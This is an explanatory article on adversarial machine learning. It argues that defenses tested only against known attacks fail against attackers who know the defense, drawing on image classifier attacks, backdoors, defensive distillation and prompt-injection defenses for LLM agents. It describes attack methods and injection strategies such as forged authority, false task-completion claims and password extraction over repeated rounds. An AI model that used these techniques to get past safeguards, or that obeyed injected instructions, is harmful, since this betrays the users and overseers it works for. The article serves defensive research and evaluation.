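# Why defenses tuned to a fixed attack distribution fail against adaptive attackers

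## What is an adaptive attack, and what is a defense tuned to a fixed set of attacks?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. The attacks range from a doctored photograph that fools an image classifier to a hidden instruction that hijacks a chatbot. A defense may change how engineers train a model, filter its inputs, or check its outputs. Many published defenses stopped the attacks their designers tried, then failed against someone who knew how they worked. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for the field, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat this as an established pattern, in which researchers publish a defense after testing it against relatively weak attackers and stronger attacks then break it.

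### Two kinds of attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier at the time, labeled correctly. They shifted the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. People can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet labeled the altered photograph "gibbon". Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the example.

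The shift follows a simple recipe. A cost function J measures how wrong the classifier's answer is on a picture x with true label y, given the model's weights θ. The gradient of J with respect to x tells the attacker, pixel by pixel, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value makes the answer worse. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the worse direction, which gives the change

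η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Changes this small can matter because they all push the output in the same direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn. For a picture with 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the output moves by about 10, though no single pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

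Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, which is an input very close to the original that the classifier gets wrong. The recipe above takes one step along the gradient, while stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

The other family of attacks happens earlier, while the model is being trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a hypothetical customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier for US traffic signs. The dishonest firm adds pictures to the training data, including some of stop signs with a yellow Post-it note attached, which it labels as speed limit signs. The trained model then classifies a stop sign with a note as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by less than 1%, so a customer who tests it on a private set of clean photographs has no reason to reject it.

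The hidden behavior is a backdoor, and the Post-it note is its trigger. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in an honestly built model, whereas somebody has to plant a backdoor. A backdoor can also survive later changes to the model. After they retrained their classifier of US traffic signs to recognize Swedish ones, the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. In language models, a trigger may be a word, a topic or a condition, and the planted behavior may appear in the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

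### What the attacker may do, and how to count success

A claim that a defense "works" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of whom it works against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, a security claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could corrupt the model's weights. A threat model should also specify the attacker's budget and whether the attacker moves before or after the defender. Whoever altered the panda moved second, working on a finished classifier, while the dishonest training firm finishes its work before the customer inspects anything, though it may well know which inspection is coming.

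*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim, which is roughly that a defense achieves 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, against an attacker with full white-box access. A white-box attacker can see everything, including the model and the defense. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the outputs, and grey-box covers the cases in between. Authors use these terms inconsistently, as Athalye and colleagues complain, so careful authors list what the attacker can see instead of relying on the label.

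Two numbers recur in the results. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Most work on language models reports it. Work on image classifiers more often reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly when each one comes under attack within the threat model. A picture x with true label y counts toward robust accuracy only if

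f(x′) = y for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, D measures the distance between two pictures and ε is the attacker's limit.

Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a few hundred samples estimate it well. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because the model must be correct on every x′, and sampling can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker searches for exactly that case. Researchers usually can't check every x′, so they run the best attack they have and count the inputs on which it fails. A better attack might succeed on more of those inputs, so the measured ASR is a lower bound on the true value and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

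### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The result of an evaluation then depends on which attack the researchers run. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. This definition excludes attacks that existed before the design was final, and it requires the attacker to work out how this particular defense operates. It also prevents an evaluator from adding limits outside the threat model, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps, which a real attacker would ignore. If the designers respond by patching the defense, the old attack no longer qualifies as adaptive, and someone has to build a new one that takes the patch into account.

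Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define adaptive attacks as those designed to target a given defense. Whether an attack is adaptive therefore depends on the defense it is used against. The same code can be adaptive against the defense it was written for but not against a later one.

An adaptive attack need not be sophisticated. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a layered defense for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents it looks up. The attacker knew only that a filter in the first layer looked for the user's question repeated word for word, and so left the question out. This took no computing power, access to the model or expertise. The paper calls the attack "adaptive but minimal" and notes that it does not establish the worst case. For anyone deciding whether to deploy the defense, this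 attack is arguably more alarming than one that needs a cluster of processors.

"Adaptive" has a second meaning, and the ambiguity affects how one reads a result. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to harden language-model agents against hidden instructions, observes that machine-learning papers use the word for attackers who know the defense, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. It proposes "defense-adaptive" for the first group and "iterative-adaptive" for the second. The split between the two communities is perhaps less clean than that, since Carlini and colleagues had attributed the defense-aware sense to security research as well.

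*RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for AI agents, tests knowledge of the defense separately from the ability to revise an attack. One attack was written using a description of the defense and then left unchanged. Two others used the same description and could be revised over as many as 200 runs per task. The unchanged attack succeeded less often than the benchmark's stock attacks, which were built without reference to RATION, so knowing the defense did not help an attacker who had only one try. A reader told only that "an adaptive attack" had failed would overestimate the system's security.

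From here on, "adaptive" has the meaning Athalye and colleagues gave it, and "iterative" means refined through repeated queries. An attack can be adaptive, iterative, both, or neither.

| | Written once | Refined by querying the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes no use of knowledge of the defense** | Static attack, such as a published list of malicious prompts | Iterative attack, such as a general-purpose search program pointed at the target |
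| **Makes use of knowledge of the defense** | Adaptive attack, such as leaving out the text that a filter looks for | Adaptive and iterative attack, such as a search aimed at the filter's decision rule |

Many recent evaluations of AI agents belong in the bottom right cell. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker the defense's prompts and decision rules, but not the weights, and allows up to 10 rounds of queries. This grey-box attacker knows the defense and has a limited chance to practice on it.

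### The usual life of a defense built on known attacks

A fixed attack distribution is the set or kind of attacks that the authors of a defense use to build and test it, chosen before any attacker has seen the result. A defense built this way tends to go through four steps:

1. The authors collect known attacks from earlier papers, public datasets or a standard attack program.
2. They train a model on those attacks, or adjust a filter until it catches them.
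3. They test the result on more attacks of the same kind.
4. They report that the attacks now almost never succeed.

An early, modest version appears in the panda paper. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training on a network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on a mixture of clean pictures and one-step adversarial examples, generating fresh examples as the network changed. The network's error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They claimed only that the model had become "somewhat resistant", which was fair. But the test used the same attack as the training. An attack distribution is fixed if one method generates all its examples, even when every example is new.

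In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later measured how misleading such a test can be. They trained a network on one-step attacks using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The network labeled 95.1% of pictures correctly when they tested it on more one-step attacks, but 0.0% when they used attacks that take many steps, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

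Test results sometimes reveal the problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes a model, again trained and tested on the same one-step attack, that labeled 76.6% of clean pictures correctly and between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones. The attack had made the pictures easier to classify. It uses the true label to compute the shift, so the pattern of the shift contains information about the label, and the network had learned to use that information. The paper calls this label leaking and advises against using such attacks to measure robustness.

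Carlini and colleagues warn that using the strongest known attack for both training and testing is also likely to overestimate a defense's robustness. The attack may have been the strongest one available beforehand, but it probably no longer is once researchers have tuned the defense against it.

Defenses for language models go through the same steps, with text instead of images. They mostly address jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a now common practice of testing defenses on fixed collections of prompts that had worked against earlier models. Several of the detectors it examines are small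 language models trained to tell harmless prompts from known attacks. Other developers train the main model on attack examples. One such model, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on the stock injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for AI agents.

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defenses, most of which were originally published with attack success rates near zero. A figure like 2% can accurately measure how often the benchmark's own injections work. But an attacker who writes new injections with the defense in mind could have a success rate anywhere from 2% to 100%.

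## Why does success against known attacks not carry over to an attacker who knows the defense?

A test on known attacks measures a defense's average performance against them, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. This difference creates a gap between reported and actual security, which developers tend to widen when they tune a defense on the same attacks they use to test it.

### An average and a maximum

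Let L(θ, a) be the loss when a defense with settings θ faces an attack a. For a filter, the loss could simply be the probability that the attack gets through. Developers who tune on a fixed attack distribution A look for the settings with the lowest average loss:

min_θ E_{a∼A} [ L(θ, a) ].

A secure defense needs a low loss under the worst attack in S, the set of all attacks that the threat model allows:

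min_θ max_{a∈S} L(θ, a).

Here the maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses a after the defender has chosen θ. When developers minimize the average instead, their choice of θ doesn't affect which attacks arrive.

A low average loss puts only a weak limit on the maximum loss. If an attack makes up a share p of the distribution and the average loss is r, the loss on that attack can't exceed r/p. This limit is useful for common attacks but often useless for rare ones, and there is no limit for attacks that the distribution leaves out.

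Take an invented example. A benchmark for a prompt-injection filter contains ten tactics. The filter blocks 99% of the attacks that use any of the first nine, but only 40% of those that use the tenth, which makes up 1% of the benchmark. The benchmark ASR is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0159,

or about 1.6%. An attacker who knows the filter will use the tenth tactic every time and succeed 60% of the time. With three independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. Even an attacker who doesn't know which tactic is weak can try each of the ten once and get through with a probability of about 63%. Real tries are rarely independent, since a filter that blocks one version of an attack will often block a close copy, so the figures for repeated tries are somewhat generous to the attacker.

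Now suppose the developers can make one improvement to this invented filter:

| | Blocks tactics 1–9 | Blocks tactic 10 | Benchmark ASR | ASR if the attacker picks the best tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 99% | 40% | 1.6% | 60% |
| Better on the common tactics | 99.9% | 40% | 0.7% | 60% |
| Better on the rare tactic | 98% | 90% | 2.1% | 10% |

Anyone who chooses by the benchmark will pick the filter that leaves the attacker's success rate at 60% over the one that cuts it to 10%.

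*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 public contest that scored each image classifier by its average accuracy over all the attacks other contestants had submitted. The winner scored 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% on some of the attacks. Another entry, which did not win, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. That minimum covers only a finite list of attacks, so a new attack designed against that classifier could lower its accuracy further.

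Training on typical perturbations also does little to protect against the worst case. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network with random noise instead of attacks, keeping the noise within the same limit ε on each pixel. The resulting networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of one-step attacks, depending on the type of noise, about as many as with no defense. Random noise covers the allowed set fairly evenly, but almost none of it resembles the worst case.

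Collecting more attacks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues adapt a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and then face another. With high probability,

error on a future attack ≤ error on the training attacks + discrepancy + sampling terms.

More training examples shrink the sampling terms but not the discrepancy, because the discrepancy measures how differently the training attacks and the future attack can rank the same models for robustness. The result is reassuring if the future attack resembles the old ones, but an adaptive attacker has an incentive to choose one that doesn't.

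### Learning the marks of the training attacks

A model that learns to recognize attacks will use any feature that separates them from ordinary inputs in its training data, even if an attacker doesn't need that feature. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* describes an example in image classifiers, called label leaking. Mądry and colleagues attribute such failures to one-step attacks producing a very restricted set of examples, which a network can overfit.

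In text, the telltale feature may be a phrase or a format. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, includes a simple detector that scores a text by how often particular words occur in it. Such a detector can learn which words past attackers used, but it doesn't represent what the text is asking for, so an attacker has an obvious reason to try rewording. For the detectors it trains, *PIDS-Bench* sets the alarm threshold to maximize F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 depends on the mix of attacks in the data, so it can miss failures on rare tactics, as in the invented benchmark above. *PIDS-Bench* acknowledges that its attacker draws from six types of injection, gets no feedback and doesn't adapt. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reports that most existing defenses against prompt injection do well on their own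 curated benchmarks and notably worse on newer or more diverse ones.

### Training that blunts the attack instead of fixing the weakness

Adversarial training can also fail in a less obvious way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on the objective

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y),

which gives equal weight to each clean picture and to its one-step attack. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, two very different kinds of network can make the attacked half small. One has a low loss everywhere within ε of the picture, so it is robust. The other has a low loss only at the point where the one-step attack happens to land:

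L(h(x_one-step), y) ≪ max L(h(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x,

where h is the network. The training objective contains only the left side of this comparison, so it can't separate the two networks. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. In such a network, the loss surface bends sharply right next to each picture, and the gradient at the picture no longer points toward the inputs that do real damage.

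Tramèr and colleagues looked for this in the network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an Inception v3 classifier trained on one-step attacks against ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The one-step attack produced on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but following them had become a poor way to find inputs with high loss.

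A minor change to the attack confirmed the diagnosis. The attacker first takes a small random step from the original picture to get away from the sharp bend, then follows the gradient from there, staying within the same total limit. This raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An undefended Inception v3 had an error rate of 69.6% under the plain one-step attack, so most of the apparent protection was gone. The new attack also beat one that took two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%, so the gradient next to the picture was worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples.

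Tramèr and colleagues also computed one-step attacks on a different, undefended network and tried them on the trained one. These attacks caused an error rate of about 36%, compared with 26.6% for attacks computed on the trained network itself. Knowing more can't really make an attacker weaker, so this result suggests that the full-access attack is broken. The earlier digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues had shown a smaller gap in the same direction, with 19.6% error from attacks computed on another network and 17.9% from direct ones.

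Researchers call this effect gradient masking, and many published defenses for image classifiers turned out to depend on it. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score on its formal objective without doing what its designers wanted. In this case, ordinary training weakened the attack that was generating its training data, though no one intended to hide the gradients.

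Adding the improved attack to the training set does not necessarily help. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the version with the random step. The classifier's accuracy was more than 90% against that attack but 18.0% against a 20-step attack.

Robustness to stronger attacks can collapse suddenly during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks a network trained on one-step attacks. Around the 13th pass over the training data, accuracy on one-step attacks jumped while accuracy on ten-step attacks dropped sharply. The jump also appeared on test images the network had never seen, so the network had overfitted to the attack method rather than to the training images. Researchers are still looking for ways to prevent this, and *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy on multi-step attacks falling to 0% within a few passes.

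One-step attacks can still be useful for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and varied only how they generated the one-step attack. When each attack started at the original picture, the network labeled 85.18% of clean pictures correctly but 0.00% of pictures under a strong multi-step attack. When each attack started from a random point within the allowed range, accuracy under the multi-step attack rose to 44.01%. It fell back to 0.00% when they doubled the step size, which pushed the altered pictures to the edge of that range. Wong and colleagues suggest that both failures occurred because the network trained on too restricted a part of the range.

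### Recomputing a strong attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues started from the worst case. Their objective is

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a picture, y its true label and δ the attacker's change. The average is still there, but it now runs over pictures, and for each picture the attacker gets the most damaging change in S. If the loss is small at that maximum, no allowed change will fool the network on that picture.

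Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with a multi-step attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and shift each one to a random point within the limit ε.
2. Using the network as it currently stands, compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel a small step in the direction that makes the answer worse.
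3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat the move and the correction several times. Mądry and colleagues used 7 rounds for CIFAR-10 and 40 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower its loss on the attacked pictures, then begin again with the next batch.

On CIFAR-10, the network correctly labeled 87.3% of clean pictures and 45.8% of pictures under a 20-step attack that could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, it correctly labeled 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% under a 100-step attack restarted from 20 random points. The CIFAR-10 result was a large improvement on the 0.0% from one-step training, but Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory".

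Goodfellow and colleagues had also recomputed their attacks as the network changed, so fresh attacks alone don't explain the improvement. It depends on how close the training attack comes to the true maximum loss. To check how close PGD comes, Mądry and colleagues took single pictures and ran it on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, and they acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that even multi-step training still suffers from the degenerate minimum.

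Training against an N-step attack is also about N times slower, which is why researchers keep returning to one-step attacks. The method needs a large network too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every picture.

### Attacks outside the training set

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would protect only against the attacks in S. The MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues resisted attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit used in training. Its accuracy fell sharply under slightly larger changes.

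An attacker can also rotate the picture first. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before applying a multi-step attack, the same network's accuracy fell to 65%. The network misread fewer than 5% of digits that were only rotated, so rotation alone does not explain the drop. When they also flipped five random pixels in each picture, accuracy fell below 50%.

One explanation for the network's earlier success is that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST picture are pure black or pure white, and only about 6% are near the middle. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes most changes of up to 0.3. An ordinary network with this rounding step, and no adversarial training, had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a multi-step attack with full access to the network. This shortcut worked against the stated threat model but gave no protection against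 rotation. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports a similar failure on ImageNet. Training with a limit on the change to each pixel did not produce robustness to kinds of attack held out of training, and testing with that limit did not measure it.

Developers could add rotations to S and retrain, but Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether anyone can list every kind of change an attacker might make.

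Language makes this harder because no equivalent of ε defines the full set of ways to phrase a malicious instruction. Developers instead use a second language model to generate attacks during training. In the final training stage of *WARD* (2026), a guard for AI agents that browse the web, the attacker and guard improve against each other. This resembles the loop used by Mądry and colleagues, except that it covers only the attacks the attacking model generates.

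### More attacks, but not more kinds of attack

He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often also produces better training data. They used RL-Hammer and PISmith, two programs that train a language model to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding it when an injection works. Both programs attacked undefended agents on 560 training pairs, each combining a user's task with a malicious task for the attacker to inject.

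PISmith was more successful than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama-8B, the other model, the two programs were much closer, with 1,783 and 1,671 injections.

He and colleagues then trained each agent on each collection in two ways. In fine-tuning, the agent learned to copy what it had done when no injection was present. In RL, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the malicious one. They tested the results on 40 task pairs from the AgentDojo benchmark, using three attacks not used in training. One was static, and two were automated searches that could make about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives each agent's ASR under the most successful of the three attacks. Its last column shows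 the results with a collection from PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own method.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, RL | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

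The more successful attacker produced the weaker defense in three of the four settings, all except fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. With 40 test pairs, each pair is 2.5 percentage points, so the gap between 25.0% and 27.5% is a single pair, as is the gap for fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Only the first row shows a large difference, of eight pairs. The results support the claim that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defense, but they are too limited to show that such attacks usually make it worse.

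He and colleagues also limited the 40 pairs to ones on which static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. They describe the test as a stress test, not an estimate of the attack success rate across all tasks.

Their explanation is that once an attacking model finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can collect rewards by repeating it everywhere. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a model can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The agent may then see thousands of versions of one trick and remain vulnerable to others.

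To test this, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful injection, and condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from outside the collection. If a program kept discovering new strategies, the score should have kept rising. For RL-Hammer, it leveled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. For PISmith, it stopped improving early and sometimes fell.

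PIPETTE gives the attacking model an extra reward when an injection succeeds and uses a strategy that the dictionary can't explain. It rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning the extra reward. The score eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B, and agents trained on the resulting attacks had the lowest ASR in all four settings. These results fit the explanation but don't settle it, because PIPETTE also collected more injections than either rival and sampled them differently, and nobody has checked the scores, which a language model assigns, against human judgment. He et al. say they have not shown that repetition is the only cause.

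The full version of PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the data it has just read contains instructions and whether its next step serves the user's task. He and colleagues ran the two search attacks against three models trained this way, and the ASR ranged from 0% to 10%. The 10% was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that had an ASR of 92.5% under the same search before the extra training.

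These are strong results against iterative attacks, but they don't show what an adaptive attacker could do. He et al. assume in their threat model that the attacker knows the defense, yet they ran both searches using standard public prompts with nothing specific to PIPETTE. The model that wrote the attacks was also small, with about 4 billion parameters. And because PIPETTE collects its attacks in a single pass from the undefended agent, it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training.

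### What an attacker learns by trying again

Repeated tries made the invented filter much easier to beat. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much repetition helps against large commercial models. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an AI agent must avoid a specific failure, such as revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

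After one round, the attack success rate was 0.0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives a slightly different range for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Some of this increase could be luck. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed about 14% of the time, which is not far below the figure for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 tries but letting only some see their earlier attempts. The attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. The sample is small, but it suggests that the attackers were learning from the replies and not just succeeding by chance. The defender's lack of memory also helped them, since giving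 it a memory of the exchange in a separate test cut the ASR from 57.4% to 31.5%.

The overall averages hid weak spots like the tenth tactic. When the agent had to protect a password, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 contests, and in 30 of 60 when Jain and colleagues repeated the test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each lost only 1 of 15 in the first test. In a scenario about accepting academic papers, Gemini lost 8 of 15 contests to forged claims of authority, while the others lost none.

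A simple defense lowered the average attack success rate without removing the weakest point. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the agent to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successes fell from 13 in 45 contests to none in the scenario about academic papers, but stayed at 18 in 45 in the password scenario. An attacker who could choose between the two scenarios would target the password.

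Jain and colleagues also saved the messages from 62 successful attacks and replayed them unchanged. The messages worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked on, but in only 11.8% of trials against the other two. A low attack success rate on a benchmark of old, successful prompts may therefore mean only that the prompts were developed against a different model.

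## What happened to the first published defenses for image classifiers?

Spam filters faced adaptive attackers before image classifiers did. Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each word in a message. They worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Developers updated the filters to catch those tricks, and spammers invented new ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter blocks a message x when

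Σᵢ log [ P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | not spam) ] > threshold,

where xᵢ is one feature of the message, such as whether a certain word appears. Every change costs the spammer something, since a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the sum below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than getting through is worth. The filter's designer can then work out that strategy and train a new filter against it.

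Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that existing methods for data that drift over time would not solve the problem, because those methods don't let the drift depend on the classifier. They also assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a filter.

### Defensive distillation

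Eleven years after the spam paper, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense for image classifiers that seemed to stop attacks almost entirely. It works on the last layer of the network, which turns a raw score for each label, called a logit, into a probability. This step is the softmax:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)/T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ(x)/T).

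Here zᵢ is the logit for label i, and T is a constant called the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defense has four steps:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on every training picture and record all the probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels.
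4. Put the second network into use with the temperature set back to 1.

Engineers already used distillation to compress large networks into small ones. Papernot and colleagues kept the network the same size and hoped distillation would make it smoother. Attacks use gradients, so a network with small gradients should be harder to attack. For fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues expected the trained weights to preserve this effect after they set the temperature back to 1, though they wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

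They tested defensive distillation with an attack that some of them had published earlier, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack could change up to 112 pixels. They ran it on 100 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels in turn. At a distillation temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

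The original paper also reported that distillation had shrunk the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰. The smaller gradients explain why the attacks failed, but they are not evidence that the network had become robust. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. When the temperature is set back to 1, these larger logits are no longer scaled down.

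If the correct label's logit is 500 higher than the next one, a temperature of 100 makes the gap effectively 5, and the second label is about 0.7% as likely as the first. At a temperature of 1, it is e⁻⁵⁰⁰ (about 10⁻²¹⁷) times as likely. A 32-bit number can't hold a value that small, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also becomes zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. But changing the temperature of a trained network never changes which logit is largest, so every picture keeps its label and the boundaries between labels don't move.

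Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of a picture's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. They restored the gradients by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax. With two other small changes to the attack, they made the distilled MNIST network assign their chosen label to 96.4% of pictures, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

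A month later they published a more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t by minimizing

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z stands for the logits, and κ sets how confident the network must be in its wrong answer. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making it succeed, and the attack finds c by binary search. The new loss function f compares logits directly rather than softmax probabilities, so it still has a usable gradient when two logits differ by 500 and the corresponding probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1.

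This attack succeeded on 100% of pictures against distilled networks for both datasets. Because it has no fixed limit on how much it can change a picture, its success rate is less informative than the distortion it needed, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. For a randomly chosen wrong label, distillation raised the average distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distortion nearly doubled, but the attack still succeeded every time against a defense whose originally reported attack success rate was 5.11%.

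Two more experiments support their diagnosis. As they raised the temperature T from 1 to 100, the older attack succeeded less often, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the distortion their own attack needed showed no relation to temperature (a correlation of −0.05). They also computed adversarial examples on an undefended network and tested them on a distilled one. With κ set high enough, nearly all of them fooled it, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients. They could not explain why the one-step attack kept failing even after they divided the logits by T.

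### Ten ways to detect an attack

Because adversarial examples were so hard to classify correctly, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. This requires some property that separates attacked images from natural ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection schemes from seven papers and found that an attacker who knew the scheme could evade every one. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use.

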